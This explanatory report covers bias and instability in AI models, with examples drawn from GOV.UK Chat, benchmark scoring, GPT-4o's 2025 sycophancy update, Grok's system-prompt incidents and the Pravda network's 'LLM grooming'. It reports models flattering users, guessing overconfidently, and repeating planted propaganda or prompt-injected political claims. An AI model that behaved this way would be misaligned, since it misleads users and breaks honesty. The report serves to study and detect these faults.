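# Bias and instability in AI models: how they distort information and how they are detected

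## What bias and instability are, and how an AI service produces an answer

Bias and instability are two faults in the answers of AI models. Bias is error or unequal treatment that leans the same way across many answers. For example, a benefits chatbot might regularly understate what people can claim, or a news assistant might cover one party more favorably than its rival. A model is unstable when its answers change between runs, wordings or dates and no relevant change in the question or the facts explains the difference. Neither word implies a motive. Both faults can produce distorted information, meaning an answer that misleads because it is false, outdated, one-sided, wrongly sourced or missing a needed qualification.

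Most of the models discussed in this report are language models. A language model is a program that reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from probabilities it calculates. People usually use a model through a service, in which other software controls what text the model receives and checks its output.

### From a question to an answer

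GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot in the app for the British government's main website, is a good example because its developers have published how it works. By mid-May 2026, more than 7,800 people had sent it over 15,000 questions, and benefits were among the most common subjects, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026). A user might type, "How much benefit can I claim?"

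The software first uses rules to screen for personal data, rejecting any question that contains a phone number, an email address or a card number, according to Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of an October 2025 pilot. A language model then sorts the question by intent. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the categories include greetings, requests for advice and questions that published guidance can answer, and that the category determines the kind of reply. The benefit question is hard to place in one category. Guidance gives rates and conditions, but the sum for one person depends on her rent, savings and household, and the government told Think Digital Partners that the tool does not aim to give personalised advice.

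The next step is retrieval, in which the service fetches documents or web pages for the model to use in its answer. The pilot's index held about 100,000 GOV.UK pages, cut into roughly 700,000 passages. A separate model turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, so the software can search by meaning instead of exact wording. A re-ranking step then gives extra weight to current and authoritative pages.

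The main model receives the selected passages, the question, the user's earlier messages and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator that the user normally does not see. In GOV.UK Chat, the operator uses the system prompt to instruct the model to rely only on GOV.UK guidance. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) advises people to clear old chats before changing the subject, because this makes the answers more accurate. The pilot's main model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, in a version dated 14 May 2025.

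All this text together is the model's context, and from here on the work is arithmetic, which Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out step by step. The model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. For each token *i* the model computes a raw score zᵢ, which is higher the better the token fits as the next piece of text. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

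pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential function makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is.

Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to about 19.13, so the top token has probability 12.18 / 19.13 = 0.637. A different temperature leaves the scores alone and changes only the probabilities:

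| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Chance of missing the likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 55% |

The software then picks one token pseudo-randomly according to these probabilities, appends it to the context, and repeats the calculation for the next token. An early pick therefore affects everything after it. Once the context gives "£80" as the answer, the model will tend to produce an explanation that fits that figure.

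Some services also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. The 0.637 above becomes −0.45. Log probabilities show how close the other candidates were in probability to the chosen token, which the finished text doesn't show.

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so programs instead choose the most likely token every time, which removes the deliberate randomness. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this randomness from an unintended kind, in which the scores themselves fluctuate between identical requests. Because of these fluctuations, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, warns testers that outputs vary even at temperature zero.

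GOV.UK Chat passes the draft through a language model again before the claimant sees it, to catch personal advice, poor quality or the wrong tone. The reply includes links to its source pages and a reminder to check them.

Distortion can enter at any point on this path. The sum that the claimant reads can change with the model's training, the system prompt, the contents of the index, the ranking of passages, the user's phrasing and earlier messages, the random choice of tokens, the servers that do the arithmetic, and the final check. A new version of the model can also change the sum, as can a new benefit rate that has not yet been added to the index.

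### Steady error and scattered error

Suppose the claimant's true entitlement is £100. Service A answers £90 every time. Service B answers £80 or £120, equally often. Service C answers £70 or £110, also equally often.

| Service | Average error | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always £90 | −10 | 0 | 100 |
| B: £80 or £120 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| C: £70 or £110 | −10 | 400 | 500 |

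The average error measures bias. Variance measures instability: it is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average. The mean squared error combines the two, since squaring stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. The three quantities obey an exact rule:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance

Statisticians usually apply this rule to a method that they retrain many times on different data. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply it to one fixed model that answers the same question many times, generally at least 30. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". This share is 0 for service A, 1 for B and 0.8 for C. In their tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, it rose as the models reasoned for longer before answering. Those tasks had known targets, which the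 method needs because bias is measured relative to a target. On a disputed political question, a tester can still measure how much the answers vary, but has to choose and defend a standard before calling them biased.

B's mean squared error is four times A's, but which service does more harm depends on whether errors are added up across all users or considered for each user. Over a million claimants with the same entitlement, A's answers would fall short by £10 million in total, while B's errors would roughly cancel. Each of B's users, however, would get a figure that is £20 out, and a user who asks only once can't average out that error.

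A would also pass any test of consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) holds that consistency, the same behaviour in repeated runs under identical conditions, must be measured separately because more capable systems are not automatically more consistent. But a perfectly consistent service can still be wrong every time.

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more stable, but it can turn instability into bias. If a model gives probability 0.6 to "£90" and 0.4 to the correct "£100", it is right in four runs out of ten with ordinary sampling and never right at temperature zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises testers not to lower the temperature just to steady their scores. In one of his worked examples, doing so raises the expected score from two thirds to three quarters, which overstates the model's accuracy if its users run it at the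 original temperature.

One trial is therefore not enough to identify bias or instability. A tester who asks once and gets "£90" may have seen the answer A always gives or an occasional answer from another service. A tester who gets "£80" from B might wrongly report that B tends to understate. Testers have to repeat a question to detect instability, and to detect bias they need known answers or a fair comparison, plus enough different questions to show that the lean is general.

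### Kinds of bias

The most familiar kind of bias is between groups of people. Testers look for it with paired prompts, two requests that are identical except for one feature, such as a name. If two claimants have the same rent, savings and household, and the service quotes a lower figure to the one with a foreign-sounding name, the difference is unjustified. A lower figure would be correct if that claimant's savings were above a legal limit.

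Tests often miss this distinction. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 assumed groups should be treated identically. But American law, for instance, requires employers to accommodate religious dress, so a shop that bans headwear may forbid an employee's baseball cap but generally not a hijab. In the paper's own tests, half of the questions require the model to distinguish between groups and half require it to treat them alike, so the tests catch models that ignore every difference as well as models that invent them. The tests also separate questions of fact from questions of value. Who may claim asylum on which grounds is largely a question of fact, while who deserves extra help in hiring depends on values that the tester ought to state.

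Political bias is uneven treatment of parties, politicians or positions. It can appear in the opinions a model expresses, the criticisms it includes and the requests it refuses. Equal results are not always fair. For example, if only one of two politicians has a fraud conviction, accurate biographies of them will differ.

A model can also lean towards whatever view its user seems to hold, which researchers call sycophancy. *Pander Score* (2026) defines factual sycophancy as support for a claim that shifts with the user's apparent stance by more than any new evidence from the user justifies. A claimant who writes "I'm sure I can get £120" should receive the same figure as one who writes "I suppose it's only £80". *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) limits the term to agreement that displaces independent judgement or a needed correction, so politeness, warmth and genuine agreement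 do not count.

Finally, models can favour certain sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1-Mini, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B. The models compared pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but different outlets' names attached. Several models consistently preferred some outlets, and instructions to ignore the source did little to change this. Some preferences are reasonable, such as trusting a medical journal more on medicine than on computer vision, but others are hard to defend. For example, GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when its full name was shown and in 53% when its X handle was shown.

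These kinds of bias overlap. A model that prefers particular newspapers for their reputation will look politically biased to anyone who only counts the political leanings of the articles it picks. Khan and colleagues found that source preferences help to explain the left-leaning news selections reported in earlier audits. A source preference can also be deliberate. GOV.UK Chat uses only government guidance, which suits questions about benefit rates better than questions about whether those rates are fair.

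### How to read a test result

Testers can never ask every possible question, so their results carry sampling error: the gap, due to luck, between the score on the questions they happened to ask and the score they would get from all such questions. Suppose a service answers 80 of 100 benefit questions correctly. For right-or-wrong scores Miller gives the standard error, the typical size of that gap, as

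standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share correct and n the number of questions. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, so it runs from about 72% to 88%. If many testers repeated the exercise with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true score. With 1,000 questions and the same share correct, the interval would shrink to between 77.5% and 82.5%.

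Asking each question several times reduces the uncertainty in the overall score, but only up to a point. In Miller's example, where questions are spread evenly from hopeless to easy, four answers per question halve the variance compared with one answer per question, and more repetition can reduce it by at most two thirds. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Ten rewordings of one question also reduce uncertainty less than ten separate questions do. The right confidence interval depends on the claim being made. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the American standards institute in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, for which the uncertainty is larger.

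A p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference. Suppose we test 20 pairs of prompts, and the prompts in each pair differ only in the claimant's name. The two sums differ in every pair, and the first name gets more in 15 of them. If names had no systematic effect, each pair would be like a coin toss, and a split of 15 to 5 or more uneven, in either direction, would occur about 4% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.04. This is not the probability that the service is fair, and it does not measure how large the difference in money is.

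Many testers report a difference whenever the p-value falls below 0.05. This rule produces a false alarm, a report of a difference where none exists, in up to 5% of tests on a service with nothing wrong. Twenty independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Hourly checks of an unchanged service at the same rate would produce more than one a day on average. With a stricter threshold, testers get fewer false alarms but miss more real faults.

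Testers also have to decide whether each answer is right, and thousands of answers are too many for people to read. They often use an automated grader, a language model that scores another model's answers, usually against a rubric. A rubric is a written list of what an answer must contain to earn each score. GOV.UK Chat's developers use graders to check, among other things, whether the facts in a reply match the guidance, and experts also review conversations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that graders make errors that can bias the scores. NAAIMES therefore tells evaluators to compare a grader's verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample.

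## How training, instructions and sources tilt a model's answers

Anthropic trained the model that wrote GOV.UK Chat's answers in the pilot before the British government added its own instructions and documents, so some tilts were already in the model by then. This section covers the causes in the same order, from the first training text to the pages a service fetches when a user asks a question.

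### Training data

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over a vast body of text and repeatedly adjusts it to give more probability to the token that actually comes next. The model therefore learns most about whatever the text covers most, and the coverage is very uneven. For Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, Touvron and colleagues reported that about 90% of the pretraining text was in English. German, the next largest language they identified, made up 0.17%.

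Thin coverage of a subject in the training text leads to false answers even if every sentence in that text is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this for hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models present as fact. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

Their proof starts from a task that is simpler than writing: sorting statements into valid and false. A tester mixes true statements with an equal number of false ones picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting, because the tester can look up the probability it gives to each statement and count the statement as valid if that probability is above a cutoff. The proof then links the two tasks:

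share of output that is false ≥ 2 × (share of sorting mistakes) − V/E − δ

V and E are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, δ, is the calibration gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cutoff and their actual frequency in the text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, and V/E is small when there are many more false statements than valid ones. So a pretrained model that is bad at telling valid statements of a certain kind from false ones must also write falsehoods of that kind.

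Sorting is easy where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates. To estimate how many such facts a model has missed, the proof borrows an idea from Alan Turing: the share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be entirely new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The exact version, which holds with 99% probability for facts without any pattern, is

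error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. With s = 0.20, E = 364, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the minimum is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. With one million examples, the minimum falls to about 8%, because the proof guarantees less for small samples.

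The theorem is about single facts, but it also has consequences for places and groups. Training text often mentions national capitals, and models rarely get them wrong. A small council's rules may appear on only one page, and a private person's date of birth in only one obituary. People who ask about places with little documentation, or whose language is rare in the training text, therefore probably get more wrong answers. This is unequal treatment even if the errors don't lean in any direction.

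Coverage doesn't explain every error. Books and articles get mentioned many times, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the Nature version of their argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest that the network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Letter counting is another exception. In ten trials in 2025, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. The model processes tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which make letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out before answering and counts correctly. Real training text also contains errors, some of them written by earlier models, and these can only raise the error rate.

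Training data can also record the wrong thing. A label is the outcome a system learns to predict, and developers often have to use a stand-in for what they want. The standard example is a prediction program, not a language model. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future health costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. More data of the same kind would not have fixed this, because the costs understated how ill Black patients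 were.

Language models also depend on stand-ins for the truth, including the answer keys of tests. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for models, and in 57% of its virology questions. A model that answers a mislabelled question correctly is marked wrong.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

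After pretraining, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant through post-training. They could use this stage to teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is unlikely to be right. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right is then worth 0.2 points on average, and declining is worth 0, so guessing always pays. If the test also deducts L points for each error, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only when

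p > L / (1 + L)

| Points lost per error | A guess pays above | Average score of a 20% guess | Average score of an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.20 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.00 | −1.00 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. Its own formula gives 3, which is also the figure in the Nature version.)

In a review of ten influential tests, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

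Penalizing errors can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer adds a point and each error subtracts one, it scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. When Kalai and colleagues added an instruction to always guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini, so its accuracy had been lower because it declined questions, not because it had learned less.

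OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the 2025 paper that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Test scores influence a model only through its developers, in two ways.

Reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts it to make high-scoring outputs more likely, can tilt a model's answers. If only correct answers score points, training never makes "I don't know" more likely. Ravikumar describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems made models more likely to call unavailable software tools, although the training involved no tools. He also cites Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), who compared two pairs of models and found that training for reasoning made them on average 24% worse at declining questions they should decline. By contrast, in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning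 When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers on test questions without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

The other way is selection, when developers compare versions of a model and keep the one with the best headline score. The Nature paper tests how this could work with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. In February 2026 the safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA from 71% to 61%, so a team that judged by accuracy would reject it. But it raised the model's score from 43 to 52 when a point was deducted for each wrong answer. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern.

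Scoring that rewards guessing doesn't fully explain why models guess. If it did, they should stop when the prompt states a scoring rule that punishes errors. The same four models declined more often as the stated stakes rose. But at stakes equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points per error, all of them scored below zero without the safeguard, so declining every question would have scored higher. The paper calls this overconfidence. Earlier reward for guessing may have caused it, since OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4 show that its probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning.

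Models trained in the same environment also differ greatly, which suggests that developers have more freedom than the argument implies. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and has no penalty for declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is more than half of the questions it did not get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, wrong answers make up 4% of the questions they did not get right. A low share is not always a sign of quality, because a model can reach it by declining nearly every hard question. The next lowest share, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

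### Training on human approval

Human judges can also reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. They may also prefer answers that agree with them, in which case training on their ratings produces sycophancy.

Suppose a claimant writes that she is sure she can get £120, when the true figure is £100. One possible reply corrects her and another agrees. A developer scores both for accuracy and for how much users like them:

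| Reply | Accuracy | Approval | Score if accuracy counts for 70% | Score if accuracy counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects her | 1 | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Agrees with her | 0 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

With these invented numbers, agreeing with the user scores higher when accuracy has a weight below 37.5%. A developer can encourage flattery without intending to, by giving too much weight to a measure of approval that seems useful.

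On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

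OpenAI's tests before the launch missed this. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but that was weak evidence of quality, because a flattering model would do well in such a trial for the same reason that it earns a thumbs-up. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results and released the update.

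By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The second account added changes to the release process:

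- Tests for sycophancy became part of the review before a launch.
- Problems of behaviour, such as hallucination or deception, could block a launch even when user trials looked good.
- OpenAI planned to let volunteers try new versions early, and to give hands-on testing more weight.
- It promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations.

This explanation comes from the company itself, which called its account of the causes an "early assessment" and did not show how much each change contributed. The company also reported that stored information about a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect.

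Measurements from 2026 show that flattery continued after that version of GPT-4o. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that, in a study of relationship advice by Cheng and colleagues (2026), AI systems approved of users' actions more often than humans did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. *Pander Score* cites a Nature paper of April 2026 that gives its finding in its title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

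How much sycophancy a test finds depends on how the test defines it. *SyPS* (2026) examines nine open-weight models, from Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.3-70B. One of its question sets uses posts from the online forum "Am I the Asshole" whose writers were judged by the forum's readers to be in the wrong, so a model that clears the writer counts as sycophantic. The readers' verdict is a proxy for the right answer. A model that excuses everybody would also look sycophantic on this test, though its leniency might have nothing to do with who is asking. Giving the model the other party's side of the same quarrel would help distinguish general leniency from sycophancy.

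Instability can also be mistaken for sycophancy. A common test counts how often a model changes its answer after the user pushes back, but an unstable model changes its answers anyway. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) corrects for this in medical multiple-choice questions put to GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3.1 and other models. The corrected sycophancy scores were consistently lower than the raw ones, especially for models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models were less sycophantic. Earlier work by Perez and colleagues had found the opposite trend, with larger models more often repeating the user's preferred answer, so size alone evidently doesn't determine how a model responds to pressure.

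### System prompts

OpenAI's late-night change to the system prompt worked quickly because a system prompt is included in every conversation. For the same reason, one bad sentence in it can tilt all of a service's answers within minutes, without any new training. Users can't see the sentence, so they may mistake the result for the model's own view.

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, had this problem several times in 2025. In February, users discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and gave the same explanation for a second incident in May, according to The Decoder (2025).

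In the May incident, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions for several hours. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that one of these questions came from a baseball podcast asking for a player's statistics. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said that someone had edited the prompt of the Grok response bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI had a review process for such edits, but it "was circumvented", according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and it published Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. That month,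 Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the number of Holocaust victims. The Decoder noted that xAI had not made clear whether the same edit was responsible.

In July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, including praise of Hitler. xAI apologised on 12 July and traced the problem to an update in the software around the model, which had been active for 16 hours. The update had brought back old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post being answered, so Grok answered extremist posts with extremist replies. This is harder for reviewers to catch than the edit in May, because no instruction had to mention Jews or Hitler to produce the remarks. Reviewers can spot an order to push a political claim by reading the prompt, but an instruction to match the user's tone looks harmless until someone tests it on hostile posts.

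The explanations for all three incidents come from xAI, and outsiders could not check who had changed what. But the May incident began suddenly and the answers were irrelevant to the questions, which fits a prompt edit well. Biases acquired slowly from training data would not make a chatbot abruptly start raising South Africa in a conversation about baseball.

### Retrieval

Retrieval can fill gaps in the training data, but the answer may then repeat faults in the retrieved pages. If GOV.UK Chat's index still contained last year's benefit rate, a model that followed its instructions perfectly would quote the old figure and link to an official source. Retrieval also doesn't remove the incentive to guess because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

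Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested how models handle new claims. From February 2026, its reporters asked several models a neutral question about each claim shortly before publishing their article on it, and again afterwards. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. In the first five months, the charity recorded 39 major errors. It did not report how many answers it checked, so the error rate can't be calculated.

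In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose poor sources. The reporters asked it whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. It correctly answered that there were no such reports, but then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as support.

The second round of questions tested whether models answered more accurately once better pages were available. After Full Fact published its articles, every model that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real corrected itself. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still described an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission. Grok corrected one false statement about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed he was not the mayor. Outdated pages or old training data could produce such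 an error, though Full Fact did not establish the cause.

Google objected that the charity had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and reported that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI also said the test did not reflect the ordinary ChatGPT service. These objections limit what we can conclude from the trial about consumer apps, but they matter less for other organisations that build services on the same developer channels.

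Some publishers may want models to pick up false pages. The best-known example is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming". The pages could enter a model's training data or turn up when a chatbot searches for an answer.

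The evidence for a large effect comes mainly from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In March 2025 it tested ten leading chatbots on false claims spread by the Pravda network and found that they repeated the claims in about a third of answers. A chatbot that avoided the Pravda sites could still pick up their claims from pages with a better reputation. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia's references and in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts.

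*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, found much less. On 22 April 2025 its authors put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They ran four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers:

| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported the false claim | 21 | 5% |
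| Cited a Pravda site | 34 | 8% |
| Cited a Pravda site in support of the false claim | 4 | 1% |

Gemini supported the false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, while Copilot provided nearly all the links to Pravda sites. The 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, so they were not independent. The uncertainty around the 5% is therefore larger than the 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 7% that independent answers would give.

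The authors also tried to work out why the links appeared. The 34 citations came from very specific prompts: 14 from NewsGuard's questions and 20 from questions that the authors had matched to obscure Pravda stories. If the network had contaminated the models generally, its sites should have turned up across all kinds of prompts about the war. The authors therefore blame data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts, choosing obscure questions, and counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

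Accounting for these differences narrows the gap between 33% and 5%. Riddle argues that the two sets of findings do not contradict each other, because propaganda works best where other information is scarce. The study acknowledges that someone can create such a data void on purpose. A publisher who invents a detailed story about a laboratory in Armenia creates a topic that no reliable source has covered. The story will not affect most answers about Armenia, but a user who has heard it and asks a chatbot about the laboratory may get the publisher's version back.

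Both tests are from spring 2025, and the low figure covers only one network. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) documents that chatbots can also link directly to Russian state media, which a count of Pravda sites would miss. Audits also don't show how often real users ask the narrow questions on which chatbots fail. The companies that run the chatbots could find out from their records, and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* suggests that they publish such data in aggregate.

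## Measuring unequal treatment of different groups of people

Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data or system prompt, but they can test its decisions. The main method comes from studies of human employers. In 2004 the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that fictitious applicants with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than equally qualified applicants with distinctively Black names. Researchers now run similar tests on language models acting as employers, triage nurses, lenders and social workers.

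### The paired-prompt test

A tester first chooses a decision that someone might delegate to a model, such as whether to interview an applicant. She collects realistic cases and writes two versions of each that differ only in the name, the stated sex or ethnicity, or the dialect. She gives the model each version in a separate conversation, so that neither answer can affect the other. She repeats this with many cases and several names per group, and compares the two decisions in each pair.

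*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested for racial bias in hiring decisions using 6,006 real American job advertisements. The researchers invented four pairs of applicants for each advertisement, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. A system prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and to answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

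Changing only one feature can be difficult. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) swapped the sex of people in real care records, but had to drop records that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy because the swapped version would have described a different situation.

### From pairs to numbers

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs of applications from groups A and B, with these results:

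| | B invited | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **A invited** | 300 | 60 |
| **A rejected** | 30 | 610 |

The model invites 360 of the A versions and 330 of the B versions. Testers can summarize the results in several ways:

- **Difference in selection rates:** 36% − 33% = 3 percentage points.
- **Selection ratio:** 33% / 36% = 0.92. A rule of thumb in US guidelines from 1978 treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.
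- **Flip rate:** the share of pairs in which the decision changes, here (60 + 30) / 1,000 = 9%.
- **Difference in error rates:** this requires knowing the right decisions. If 400 of the résumés deserve an interview, and the model rejects 60 of them in the A version and 80 in the B version, it wrongly rejects 15% of good A applicants and 20% of good B applicants, a difference of 5 points.

Only the 90 pairs with different decisions can show which group the model favours. If the name had no effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test compares the two counts, b = 60 and c = 30:

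(b − c)² / (b + c) = 30² / 90 = 10

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002). Gao and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. That gives 9.3 here, and p is still about 0.002. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 1 to 5 points.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the A and B applications had come from two separate sets of 1,000 résumés, the same rates of 36% and 33% would give a p-value of about 0.16, because one set might simply contain better résumés. A tester with separate samples can estimate how many cases she needs in each group:

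n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / gap²

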